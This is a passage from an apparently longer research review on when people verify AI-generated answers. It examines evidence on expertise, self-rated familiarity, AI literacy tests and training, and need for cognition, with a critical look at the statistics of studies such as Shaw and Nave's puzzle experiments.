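Programmers can check AI-generated code by running it, but code that runs may still contain a security flaw or a wrong assumption. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites research showing that both novices and experts struggle to detect errors in code from language models. According to *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), professional developers are better at identifying problems but still rely on AI for tasks within their expertise. It also notes that most of the evidence comes from separate studies of professionals and students, which makes the two groups hard to compare.

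*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed professional software engineers with different levels of experience as they coded with AI assistants. Some had learned their trade before AI tools were widely available, some had adopted the tools in mid-career, and some had always used them. An engineer's group did not reliably predict how well they handled security. Earlier research had found exploitable weaknesses in roughly 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot wrote for high-risk situations, so the engineers probably did have flaws to catch.

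Engineers trained before AI have usually written more code by hand than those trained since, but they have spent a smaller part of their careers working with AI. If both kinds of practice improve security, comparing the two groups could hide both effects.

*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) measured expertise more directly, by testing programmers' knowledge of development. The participants tried to solve a programming problem alone and then received an AI solution, with or without explanatory comments written by the AI. Li and colleagues measured adoption by how closely the submitted code resembled the AI's. Comments affected adoption regardless of expertise, so the AI's explanations seem to have influenced skilled programmers too.

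But a programmer who tests the AI's code, finds that it works and submits it unchanged gets the same similarity score as one who submits it without reading it. Comments may also make code easier to inspect, which would give experts a good reason to respond to them.

*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) reports a pattern similar to the one among the hematologists. Novice programmers solved more debugging tasks with a language model than without one, while experienced programmers did somewhat better without it. The experienced programmers may have lost time evaluating poor suggestions or accepted some they should have rejected, but the number of tasks solved doesn't show which happened.

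Scientists who write code with AI may know one part of the work much better than another. In *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), most participants were confident that they could verify the code, but the logs contained several cases where they had not successfully verified it. The researchers hadn't designed the study to find such failures, so it can't show how common they are. Some participants judged whether the code was correct by reading the model's explanation of it, which can repeat the mistake in the code.

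Knowing biology may help someone notice that a graph shows an impossible growth rate, but not that the script dropped half of the samples without warning. Whether people can spot an error depends on whether their knowledge covers it, and studies that classify people only as experts or novices can miss this.

When the error does fall within their field, experts can use both their knowledge and their familiarity with the sources. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes researchers testing a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. One went back to the paper to see whether the system had used the correct sections. Another noticed a logical inconsistency because the system had not treated two states as mutually exclusive. But evaluating the system was their task in the study, so they may check less carefully in their ordinary work.

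### Feeling familiar with a subject

These studies define expertise in different ways. A medical license shows that someone once met a standard, though not necessarily in the subject of the question. Years of experience are easy to count but are a weak measure of what a person learned. A test measures what someone knows now, and few of these studies used one. The easiest method is to ask people how familiar they feel with a topic, but their answers can be misleading.

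Yazan and colleagues asked participants how familiar they felt with the topic after each of the six questions. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who felt more familiar with the topic were less accurate (−0.45, as reported earlier) and more likely to agree with the chatbot (0.42, p = 0.008). For an average participant using the neutral chatbot, the estimated chance of agreeing with a wrong answer is about 35%, rising to about 46% when familiarity is one standard deviation higher.

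People who rated themselves as more familiar with the subject were more accurate when the chatbot was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Real knowledge should help in both cases, because someone who knows the answer will accept the chatbot's answer if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. The familiarity rating therefore mostly reflects a tendency to agree with the chatbot.

One of the questions suggests how this could happen. When the chatbot was wrong about the deadliest single man-eating animal, it answered the Anopheles mosquito. The correct answer is an individual animal, the Champawat tigress. Many people have read that mosquitoes kill more humans than any other animal, so the topic would feel familiar to them, and what they know could make the wrong answer more convincing.

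Participants also gave the rating after reading the chatbot's answer and doing any searches, either of which could have made the topic feel more familiar. A better measure would test people on related facts before they see the answer.

Felt familiarity did not clearly predict page visits, so it remains uncertain whether a false sense of knowledge discourages external checking.

### Why a gap between groups may not come from knowledge

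Experts differ from novices in more than knowledge. Lawyers, for example, face penalties that most chatbot users don't. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts have treated invented citations as lawyers' failures to verify, not as excusable errors by a tool. A lawyer who checks every citation may do so because a judge could punish her, and a layperson facing the same penalty might check just as often. Expertise, legal databases and professional rules together still don't guarantee that a lawyer checks, as the sanctions cases show. These cases can't show how often lawyers check, because an invented citation that a lawyer catches in time never reaches a court.

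Access to other sources matters too. A hospital specialist can ask a colleague or open a database her employer pays for. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a qualitative study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, participants said that having few colleagues to ask increased the risk of accepting a model's suggestion without enough cross-checking. Some also thought younger or less experienced doctors were more susceptible. If junior doctors more often work without someone to ask, it would be difficult to separate the effect of inexperience from the effect of having few colleagues to consult.

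Most of the experiments removed these differences, so knowledge may explain more of a gap in checking found in an experiment than of one found in a hospital. But removing them also made the task less realistic. A wrong diagnosis in a written case doesn't harm a patient or end a career, so physicians may check less in a study than at work, and the experimental gap may be a poor guide to everyday behavior.

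The medical comparisons suggest that long experience helps people recognize some wrong advice, though the best evidence for this comes from 27 radiologists and a simulated system. The comparisons provide almost no evidence on whether experts open more or fewer outside sources. A stronger test would be to give dermatologists and hematologists the same faulty answers about both skin and blood diseases, with the same sources available, and log which sources they open. Each doctor's license, habits and stakes would be the same for both subjects, and only her knowledge would differ.

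## Does understanding how AI works lead people to check it?

Someone who knows nothing about blood diseases can still know that chatbots invent references. Such knowledge about chatbots is part of AI literacy. It applies to every subject, and a school can teach some of it in an afternoon. Its effect on checking is hard to determine, partly because researchers measure AI literacy in two ways whose results barely agree.

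### Rating yourself and taking a test

Most questionnaires ask people to judge their own understanding of AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) cites a 2024 review that found 16 AI literacy scales, of which 13 used self-ratings and three used questions with right answers. The self-rated scale in *MAILS* (2023) covers using, understanding and recognizing AI, AI ethics, and people's confidence that they can learn and solve problems with AI. In *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) instead built a test of 51 multiple-choice questions on similar topics and on generative AI.

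Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan both a self-rating and a test. Under the heading of using AI, the self-rating included the statement "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks." A test question under the same heading asked which of four classroom tasks about a video game best suits a chatbot set to a high "temperature", which makes its output more varied. The correct answer is brainstorming new character designs. A teacher who uses ChatGPT every day could honestly agree with the statement and still get the test question wrong.

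Correlations between the parts of the self-rating and the parts of the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. The self-rating for evaluating AI, which sounds closest to checking, had a correlation of only 0.10 with test scores for evaluating what AI can do.

Verí combined three other studies that compared total scores and found a correlation of 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.16. If both scores follow bell curves, 52% of people who rate themselves above the median also score above the median on the test, compared with 50% by chance. Random measurement error explains little of the weak correlation. Markus and colleagues found a correlation of 0.04, and correcting it for the reliability of the two scales (0.83 and 0.77) raises it only to 0.05. Their test correlated at 0.58 with another knowledge test. However, all three studies come from one research program, and the largest reports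 a correlation and a p-value that don't match. Without that study, the estimate is 0.11, which is still very low.

A self-rating may therefore reflect enthusiasm or frequent use as much as knowledge. Instruction may also raise self-ratings. When Zhang and colleagues looked separately at the 186 teachers who had learned something about AI literacy, they found a group of 75 who rated themselves slightly above average but scored average or below. They found no such group among the 102 teachers who had not. Courses might build confidence faster than knowledge, or confident teachers might be keener to take courses.

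In the survey of workers in 47 countries, AI literacy predicted more critical engagement. But both measures came from the same questionnaire, and people who like to describe themselves as good with AI may also like to describe themselves as careful. The browser-log experiment also used self-rated literacy, which predicted participants' accuracy when the chatbot was wrong but didn't predict their page visits.

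Tests of AI knowledge also have limits. Verí reports that scores on one 20-question test predicted performance on AI-supported tasks better than self-rated ChatGPT skill did. But Zhang and colleagues point out that some of its questions cover technical terms such as tokenization, so a low score may only show that someone doesn't know the vocabulary. A high score doesn't show that someone checks a model's answers either, since a person can know why models invent references and still not look them up.

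Asking people directly about checking gets closer to the behavior. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire by Lau and colleagues on verification, reflection and motivation to understand. People with higher scores used verification strategies that were more varied, used them more often, and judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT model. These results support the questionnaire as a measure of careful use, but they don't show that knowing about AI made anyone careful.

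### Why literacy could raise or lower checking

Understanding how AI works is expected to lead people to check it more by raising p, the believed chance of error. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a large encyclopedia may put that chance at 2%, below the 4.2% threshold in the first example of the expected-cost rule, and never check. Someone who knows that the model produces likely-sounding text, true or not, may put it at 10% and check. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) takes this view and predicts that students with higher AI literacy will use AI no less than others, but will shift toward verifying and evaluating its output.

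Knowledge should also change which answers people check. Suppose an AI-literate user puts the chance of error at 1% when the chatbot shortens a paragraph she has pasted in, and at 20% when it cites an obscure article. She checks only the citation. A user who vaguely distrusts all AI and puts the chance at 6% for every answer checks both. Like the pharmacist's expertise, AI literacy could therefore lead people to check less without catching fewer errors.

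Skill may also make people feel in control. A user who has learned to write detailed prompts may believe that she has already prevented most errors. She could be partly right. If better prompts cut the chance of an error from 10% to 3%, skipping a two-minute check makes sense under the rule. But if they cut it only to 8% and she believes it is 3%, she checks too little.

### Less trust, and less desire to use AI

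Of the 115 students in Bouyzourn and Birch's survey, 77 studied computer science. The 46 students who said they understood how language models work gave ChatGPT an average trust rating of 3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.35 among the 69 who said they didn't or weren't sure. Trust differed more by frequency of use, averaging 3.43 among students who used ChatGPT more than once a week and 2.85 among the others.

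In a regression that included both characteristics, understanding the models was associated with lower odds of giving a higher trust rating (coefficient −0.90, odds ratio 0.41, p = 0.044), and frequent use was associated with higher odds (coefficient 1.14, odds ratio 3.1, p = 0.003). The two nearly cancel, so a frequent user who understands the models would trust ChatGPT about as much as an occasional user who doesn't. If people who understand AI also tend to use it a lot, a survey that doesn't account for frequency of use could miss the effect of understanding.

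The result for understanding only just reached significance and depends on students' own ratings. Computer science students, who might be expected to know more, trusted ChatGPT no less than other students. Verí describes a study of 800 Israeli adults by Klein-Avraham and colleagues that gives firmer support because it tested people on how to judge AI-generated information. Those who scored higher trusted generative AI less.

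One interview in Bouyzourn and Birch's study, which did not measure checking, suggests that checking can come before understanding. A postgraduate student had started to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, then looked up its references and found that they didn't exist. If many people learn about AI's weaknesses this way, literacy and checking would be correlated even if teaching literacy had no effect on checking.

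Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested people's knowledge of AI and found that those who knew less generally wanted to use it more. Their results convert to correlations of −0.23 for 234 undergraduates asked about using AI for writing assignments, −0.28 for 401 people asked how often they had used AI tools in the past six months, and −0.32 for 1,006 Americans asked whether they would prefer AI or a person to do five tasks. The correlation was only −0.07 for 1,000 people asked about AI products in general.

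Tully and colleagues attribute this to AI seeming magical. People who don't know how a program can write a poem are more likely to feel awe when it does, and the awe makes them want to use AI. But in a further experiment, people with more AI literacy had the stronger preference for AI on tasks that don't seem to need human qualities such as humor or emotion.

In the sample of 1,000, people with higher literacy rated AI as more capable (a correlation of about 0.15), although they were less interested in using it. This doesn't fit easily with the expected mechanism, because people who consider AI more capable might expect fewer errors and check less. However, a general rating of capability may reveal little about whether people know AI's particular weaknesses, since someone can be impressed by AI and still know that it invents references.

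These studies measured people's desire to use AI, which differs from whether they check it. The undergraduate study combined the two in one scale. For each assignment, students chose from five options, ranging from not using AI at all (1) to submitting its text as written (5). Option 4 was to have AI complete the assignment but fact-check it before submitting. A one-point drop could therefore mean that a student had started checking (5 to 4) or had taken over more of the writing (4 to 3). Tully and colleagues analyzed the average score and whether students would use AI at all, so neither result isolates fact-checking.

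Even if literacy has no effect on the share of answers people check, greater use leaves more answers unchecked. Someone who checks half of the answers they get accepts 20 unchecked answers a week if they get 40, and ten if they get 20.

### Feeling literate and overestimating the result

Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments by Daniela da Silva Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues on how well people judge their own performance when using ChatGPT. About 500 people answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, half of them with ChatGPT. They then estimated how well they had done, and could earn extra money for accurate estimates. People did better with ChatGPT but overestimated their performance, and those who considered themselves more AI literate overestimated it more.

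This finding concerns people who consider themselves AI-literate, although Welsch summarizes it as "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". People who overrate their knowledge of AI will probably overrate their test performance too, which could produce the result even if knowledge has no effect. Since self-rated literacy hardly correlates with tested literacy, people who score high on literacy tests may not show the same overconfidence.

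Most participants sent ChatGPT a single prompt per question, often by pasting in the question, and accepted its solution. This suggests little checking, although participants could have worked through the logic in their heads. The university's account links self-rated literacy to overestimation, but not to the number of prompts. People who think they have done well have less reason to go back over their answers, so the self-described experts may have checked less, but this is a guess.

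### Risk messages about health questions

When researchers test AI literacy, the overconfident people can be those who know least. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, asked 500 American adults two multiple-choice questions, one on what language models are and one on how to approach the information they provide. Of the 500, 116 saw only the usual warning that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 first read a series of cards about specific risks, each with an example of a poor answer to a health question.

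All participants then viewed five scripted health conversations with a chatbot. Afterwards they rated their trust in AI for health information, their comfort with AI and with ordinary web search for five kinds of health need, and their confidence in deciding when to use AI. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether participants checked what AI told them.

Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among people who read the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the usual warning. Confidence in deciding when to use AI was almost the same, at 3.85 and 3.97. These averages hide a difference by literacy. Among people who saw only the usual warning, those with the lowest test scores trusted AI most and were the most confident about when to use it. Combining the average differences with the coefficients for literacy (0.31 for trust and 0.42 for confidence) gives these rough estimates of what the cards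 did:

| Literacy score (out of 2) | Effect on trust | Effect on decision confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

The messages brought less literate people closer to the more literate in trust and confidence. Zhou and colleagues see this as a correction of misplaced trust, which is plausible, but they didn't test whether anyone's decisions about using AI improved. A two-question test is also a crude measure of literacy. One question is about how to treat a model's information, so a high score may partly show that someone already knew to be careful.

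These analyses of several personal characteristics were exploratory, and the paper gives the number of tests as both 10 and 15. With either number, the result for literacy and confidence (p = 0.001) remains significant after a strict correction for multiple tests, but the result for literacy and trust (p = 0.033) does not. Self-rated familiarity with language models did not significantly change the effect of the messages.

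The cards' effect on decision confidence also seemed to depend on need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking. The cards lowered confidence by an estimated 0.3 points for people one standard deviation below average in need for cognition and raised it by 0.1 for people one standard deviation above. This difference (p = 0.019) would not be significant after the correction either. People who dislike analytical thinking may have found the risks confusing. Need for cognition did not significantly change the cards' effect on trust.

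Half of the card sets also explained why models make these errors, for instance because they generate text by probability. If understanding how models work makes people wary, the explanations should have reduced trust further. The estimated reduction was small and not quite significant (p = 0.071), and the explanations did not affect decision confidence.

The experiment's closest measure of checking was its comparison of AI with web search. People who read the cards preferred AI less relative to search for medical questions and for help living with a health condition. But someone who starts with a search engine hasn't checked an AI answer. In written comments, participants often said that people should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

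### Training people to understand AI

Experiments that teach AI literacy can separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of traits common among people who acquire it. The experiments described here measured self-ratings, decisions about wrong answers, or behavior in the chat, but none counted how often people consulted an outside source.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 participants played the part of a language model in training. Afterwards they rated their own AI literacy higher than 133 people in a control group rated theirs (55.2 compared with 51.4). Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in the two groups (0.43 and 0.37 points), possibly because both activities discussed the limitations of AI. There is little sign that the role-play made people warier of AI than the control activity did.

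Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested whether teaching students about ChatGPT helps them reject its errors. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school seniors to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it predicts words, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved eight math puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, four of which were wrong.

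| Suggestions accepted | Brief introduction | Literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct suggestions | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Difference | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |

Students who read the literacy text accepted fewer correct and incorrect suggestions, but only the drop in correct suggestions accepted was statistically significant. If anything, they were worse at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The text seems to have made them more doubtful in general without helping them find the errors. They also took about as long to decide as the other students (1.56 minutes on average, compared with 1.64), so their decision times don't suggest that they reworked the puzzles more.

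The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on wrong suggestions runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. The design may also have put careful students at a disadvantage. Students who declined a suggestion to solve the puzzle themselves then had to choose from a list that left out ChatGPT's answer, so they could not return to it even if it was correct.

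Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments with simulated AI systems in which short texts did make people less likely to accept wrong advice. One of these texts was a warning that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. A specific warning like this may be easier to act on than a general lesson about how ChatGPT works, because people then know which answers to doubt.

A longer course with practice had more encouraging results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 students, typically aged 13 to 15, at a French middle school. Seventy-six of them attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, where they practiced judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, all 116 used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot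 needed.

Students who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their judgments of whether the chatbot had answered correctly also depended more on whether the prompt was complete, which suggests they were better at recognizing poor answers. Their final scores were slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

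The workshop therefore seems to have improved how well students judged answers and how often they questioned the chatbot. Clerc and colleagues did not teach students to check answers against external sources or measure whether they did. They also assigned whole classes by timetable, so existing differences between classes may explain part of the result. Students' responses to a questionnaire about ChatGPT, which asked among other things whether they knew its limits, had a correlation of only 0.01 with their final scores.

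Training can also improve the AI's answers. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people complete ranking tasks about survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Participants did this before and after training in how to write prompts. After the training, the assistant was less likely to repeat a participant's mistakes, and its advice improved. All participants received some kind of training, so practice may account for part of the gain. Errors still carried through the conversations, so participants still had mistakes to catch after training.

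## Do people who enjoy thinking check more?

Training can teach people where chatbots fail, but they still have to make the effort to check. Some people enjoy mental effort, such as doing hard crosswords, while others avoid it when they can. Psychologists call this difference need for cognition, and it might help predict who checks.

### What the trait is and how researchers measure it

According to *Survey on Individual Differences in Visualization* (2020), the term "need for cognition" dates from 1955, when it meant a need to organize situations in a meaningful way. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty later described people with a high need for cognition as tending to seek out information and reflect on it. People with a low need for cognition rely more on experts, famous people, rules of thumb or comparisons with others. They could come to rely on a chatbot that always sounds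 confident in the same way they rely on experts.

Cacioppo and Petty's 1982 questionnaire had 34 statements, but researchers now mostly use an 18-statement version. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, includes this version. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). One statement is about preferring complicated problems to easy ones. Another is about thinking no harder than necessary, and agreeing with it lowers the score. Studies of AI often use far fewer statements. Shaw and Nave used five, and *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) used three. Short versions save time but usually measure a trait less precisely, which makes a real relationship harder to detect.

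Enjoying thinking is different from being good at it. Psychologists often measure reasoning with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together, and the bat costs €1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the pair would cost €1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. *Do students need to think hard?* (Moșoi, Maican and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of 944 people in which scores on this test had a correlation of 0.22 with need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking. In the paper's own sample of 487 students, the correlation was 0.13. Even the higher figure means that the two measures share only about 5% of their variation.

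Need for cognition also differs from a habit of reflecting on one's work, which predicted self-reported critical thinking in the survey of knowledge workers. A nurse who dislikes puzzles may still review her notes after every shift because her job requires it.

Under the expected-cost rule, need for cognition should reduce the perceived effort of both checking an answer and doing the task without AI, so people who enjoy thinking may ask AI less often. Many checks also require little thought. Looking up a museum's opening hours, for example, is probably as dull for someone who loves hard problems as for anyone else.

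### Seven puzzles and an unreliable assistant

The most detailed evidence on the trait comes from Shaw and Nave, who ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total and preregistered their hypotheses and plans for each. Participants typed their answers to seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Most could consult an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that appeared next to the puzzle. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

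In Study 1, 121 people in a university laboratory worked on puzzles without the assistant and 238 had access to it. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Counting the puzzles on which they didn't consult it, people with access solved 71.0% when the assistant was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with access were also more confident in their answers (77.0% on average, compared with 65.3%), and their confidence did not fall significantly if they happened to get more puzzles on which the assistant was wrong.

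Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". The 80% figure overstates the assistant's influence, because some people who followed its wrong advice would have made the same mistake alone. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and people without it got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Comparing the accuracy of people with and without the assistant avoids this problem. Access to an assistant that gave wrong answers lowered people's accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with the assistant solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people without it.

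### Trust, intelligence and enjoyment of thinking

After the puzzles, participants answered questionnaires on trust in AI and need for cognition, and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. The table gives the results from Study 1 as odds ratios for an increase of one standard deviation, with p-values in brackets. "Faulty puzzles" are those on which the assistant was set to be wrong, whether or not the participant consulted it.

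| Trait | Consulted the assistant | Solved faulty puzzles | Followed wrong advice after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 (0.007) | 0.36 (<0.001) | 3.47 (<0.001) |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (0.062) | 1.96 (<0.001) | 0.23 (<0.001) |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 (0.019) | 1.86 (0.002) | 0.74 (0.410) |

People who trusted AI more asked the assistant more often and were more likely to accept its mistakes. An odds ratio of 3.47, applied directly to the average of 79.8%, would raise the share who follow wrong advice to 93%. The true change is probably smaller, because these models, like the one for page visits, account for differences between participants' baselines. Participants also rated their trust only after the puzzles, so some of the relationship could again exist because their experience with the AI affected their trust.

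Fluid intelligence, by contrast, was associated with accepting wrong advice less often. By the same rough calculation, a one-standard-deviation increase would lower the share who follow it from 80% to 48%. Checking a puzzle mentally only exposes an error if the person can solve the puzzle, so intelligence should raise d, the chance that a check works. The relationship may be weaker in other tasks, because the intelligence test and the puzzles both consist of short reasoning problems. Reasoning alone can't show, for example, that a plausible court case doesn't exist.

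In Study 1, people with a higher need for cognition asked the assistant less and solved more of the faulty puzzles. Once they had asked, they were not reliably less likely to follow wrong advice, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.36 to 1.51, which corresponds to anywhere from 59% to 86% of people following the advice. The interval is wide because, judging by the reported rates, participants received wrong advice only about 440 times and rejected it about 90 times.

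Shaw and Nave also measured need for closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. It had no clear relationship with asking or accuracy, but people who scored higher were more likely to adopt the assistant's answers (odds ratio 2.11, p = 0.036).

### The later experiments and the pooled analysis

In Study 2, 485 people could use the assistant on all but one of the puzzles, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Trust in AI again predicted both asking for advice and following it. Need for cognition did not significantly predict either (p = 0.101 for asking and 0.161 for following), and neither did fluid intelligence. The analysis of following seems to combine right and wrong advice, which may partly explain the result for intelligence. An able person should accept right advice and reject wrong advice, which would leave little overall relationship between intelligence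 and following. Time pressure did not noticeably change how any of the traits related to asking or following.

In a separate comparison in Study 2, people who consulted the assistant at least twice scored lower on need for cognition (3.36 on average) than people who consulted it once or never (3.57). The reported p-value, below one in a billion, greatly overstates the evidence for this difference. The test has about 2,400 degrees of freedom for 485 people, so it must have counted each person several times. Counting everyone once would give a p-value between about 0.01 and 0.02.

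In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, while the others rejected 20.0%. Many people who accept a wrong answer can evidently do better. It is unclear how much of the difference came from extra effort, since the feedback also showed participants that the assistant made mistakes.

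Shaw and Nave then pooled the three studies with a small additional online sample. Across all participants, the odds of solving a puzzle were about 16 times as high when the assistant was right as when it was wrong. Each additional standard deviation in need for cognition multiplied this ratio by 0.83, which would reduce it from 16 to about 13. Need for cognition had a smaller effect than fluid intelligence, which multiplied the ratio by 0.69, or trust, which multiplied it by 2.81.

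A second pooled analysis covered only cases in which people had asked for advice and received wrong advice. They followed it in 73.2% of these cases, rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer in 7.1%. Need for cognition more than halved the odds of following the advice rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle (odds ratio 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.64). The odds ratio was 0.37 for fluid intelligence and 4.36 for trust.

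The pooled result changes the conclusion from Study 1. The pooled estimate lies within Study 1's confidence interval, so that study was probably too small to detect the relationship. But the pooled analysis also uses a different outcome. It leaves out people who rejected the advice and still got the puzzle wrong, so it measures skill at solving puzzles as well as willingness to reject an answer. People who enjoy thinking tend to be slightly better at such puzzles, which may account for some of the 0.46.

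Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of the research for managers, describes people who enjoy thinking and reason well as "better protected" and more likely to notice that something is off. The pooled results support the first claim, but the second is a guess, because the experiments recorded people's answers and not how they reached them. Someone could rework the puzzle carefully, make the same tempting mistake, and accept the wrong answer.

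### Asking less or checking more?

The figures from Study 1 allow a rough estimate of how much people with a high need for cognition gained by asking less. An odds ratio of 0.65 would lower their use of the assistant on faulty puzzles from 53% to about 42%. People who asked and got wrong advice ended up with the right answer only about 15% of the time, compared with 46% for people who had no assistant. Asking less would therefore raise accuracy on faulty puzzles by

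(0.53 − 0.42) × (46 − 15) ≈ 3 percentage points

The odds ratio of 1.86 for solving faulty puzzles implies a much larger rise, from 31.5% to about 46%. Both figures are probably too high as averages, for the reason given above, but asking less seems to explain only a small part of the advantage. Skill at the puzzles probably explains some of the rest. More careful checking of the assistant's answers could explain the remainder, though Study 1 didn't detect such an effect directly.

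When the assistant was right, however, people who asked accepted its answer 93% of the time, so the same reduction in use would lower accuracy in those cases by about 5 points. With an assistant that is right half the time, asking less would slightly lower accuracy overall. Current chatbots rarely fail on short puzzles like these, so outside the laboratory asking less would lower accuracy more and would seldom protect people from a wrong answer.

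It is also uncertain whether people who enjoy thinking use AI less. In 2023, Moșoi and colleagues gave 487 Romanian students four financial problems, such as calculating the interest on €2,500 over three years. Students could use a search engine, ChatGPT, a spreadsheet or pen and paper, and reported which tools they had used. According to the paper's abstract, students with high need for cognition and cognitive reflection relied less on AI, but its tables show otherwise. The correlation between need for cognition and AI use was 0.02, and with this many students, a true correlation more negative than about −0.07 is unlikely. Students who scored higher on cognitive reflection used AI slightly more (a correlation of 0.10).

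The tasks may explain the difference from Shaw and Nave's first study. People who like puzzles have a reason to solve them themselves, but may be glad to let ChatGPT calculate compound interest. ChatGPT was also new in early 2023, and curious students may have wanted to try it. Need for cognition had a more positive relationship with AI use among students from outside economics than among economics students (p = 0.023). These results don't show who checked ChatGPT's answers, because the researchers recorded which tools students used but not what they did with the answers.

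An experiment that gives everyone advice can rule out the explanation that people who enjoy thinking just ask for it less. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions on science, logic and general knowledge, then received advice on five, usually in a conversation with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, true or false. The students then answered again.

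Across the first three experiments, students were 3.9 percentage points less likely to adopt the answer the AI argued for, for each standard deviation higher they scored on need for cognition. So some people who enjoy thinking resist advice they have already received, but the effect is small. The AI persuaded students 84% of the time on the questions they had been least sure about, and 42% of the time when it argued against the correct answer they had been surest of. How sure students were of a particular answer seems to have mattered far more than their personality.

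The finding is also exploratory. Jones and colleagues measured need for cognition as one of ten parts of a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. After correction for the number of parts tested, the result for adopting the AI's answer just missed significance (p = 0.054), but the result for changes in confidence remained significant (p = 0.009). Within single experiments, the questionnaire as a whole was only weakly and inconsistently related to persuasion.

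More importantly, the estimate combines true and false advice, so a student who rejects a correct answer counts as resisting persuasion, just like one who catches an error. Jones and colleagues suggest that people with a low need for cognition may be less willing to work through the AI's dense arguments. That would be a failure to check, but we would see the same result if people with a high need for cognition were more attached to their own answers. Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject did not resist more.

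### Close attention to a wrong answer

An experiment from before ChatGPT shows how people can think about AI advice and still miss its errors. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and similarity in flavor. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

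Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. To encourage others to think first, Buçinca and colleagues had them wait 30 seconds, press a button to see the suggestion, or make their own choice before seeing it. The researchers also measured need for cognition with four statements and divided participants at the median. The table shows which ingredient participants chose to replace when the AI was wrong.

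| Need for cognition | Design | Right ingredient | AI's wrong ingredient | Another wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Immediate suggestion | 8% | 77% | 16% |
| Low | Immediate suggestion | 9% | 50% | 38% |
| High | Think first | 29% | 57% | 15% |
| Low | Think first | 26% | 37% | 39% |

When the AI's suggestions appeared immediately, people who enjoyed thinking caught its errors no more often than people who didn't, and they followed its wrong suggestions more often (77% versus 50%). The study did not test whether that gap could be due to chance. People with no AI found the right ingredient on the same meals 49% of the time, so both groups would have done much better without the AI.

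The low scorers followed the AI less often, but they also chose another wrong ingredient more than twice as often and did worse on the task as a whole, so their lower rate doesn't show that they were more careful. They may have paid less attention to both the photograph and the advice, while the high scorers studied the AI's explanation and found it convincing. Counting only how often people accept wrong advice would make the low scorers look like the better checkers.

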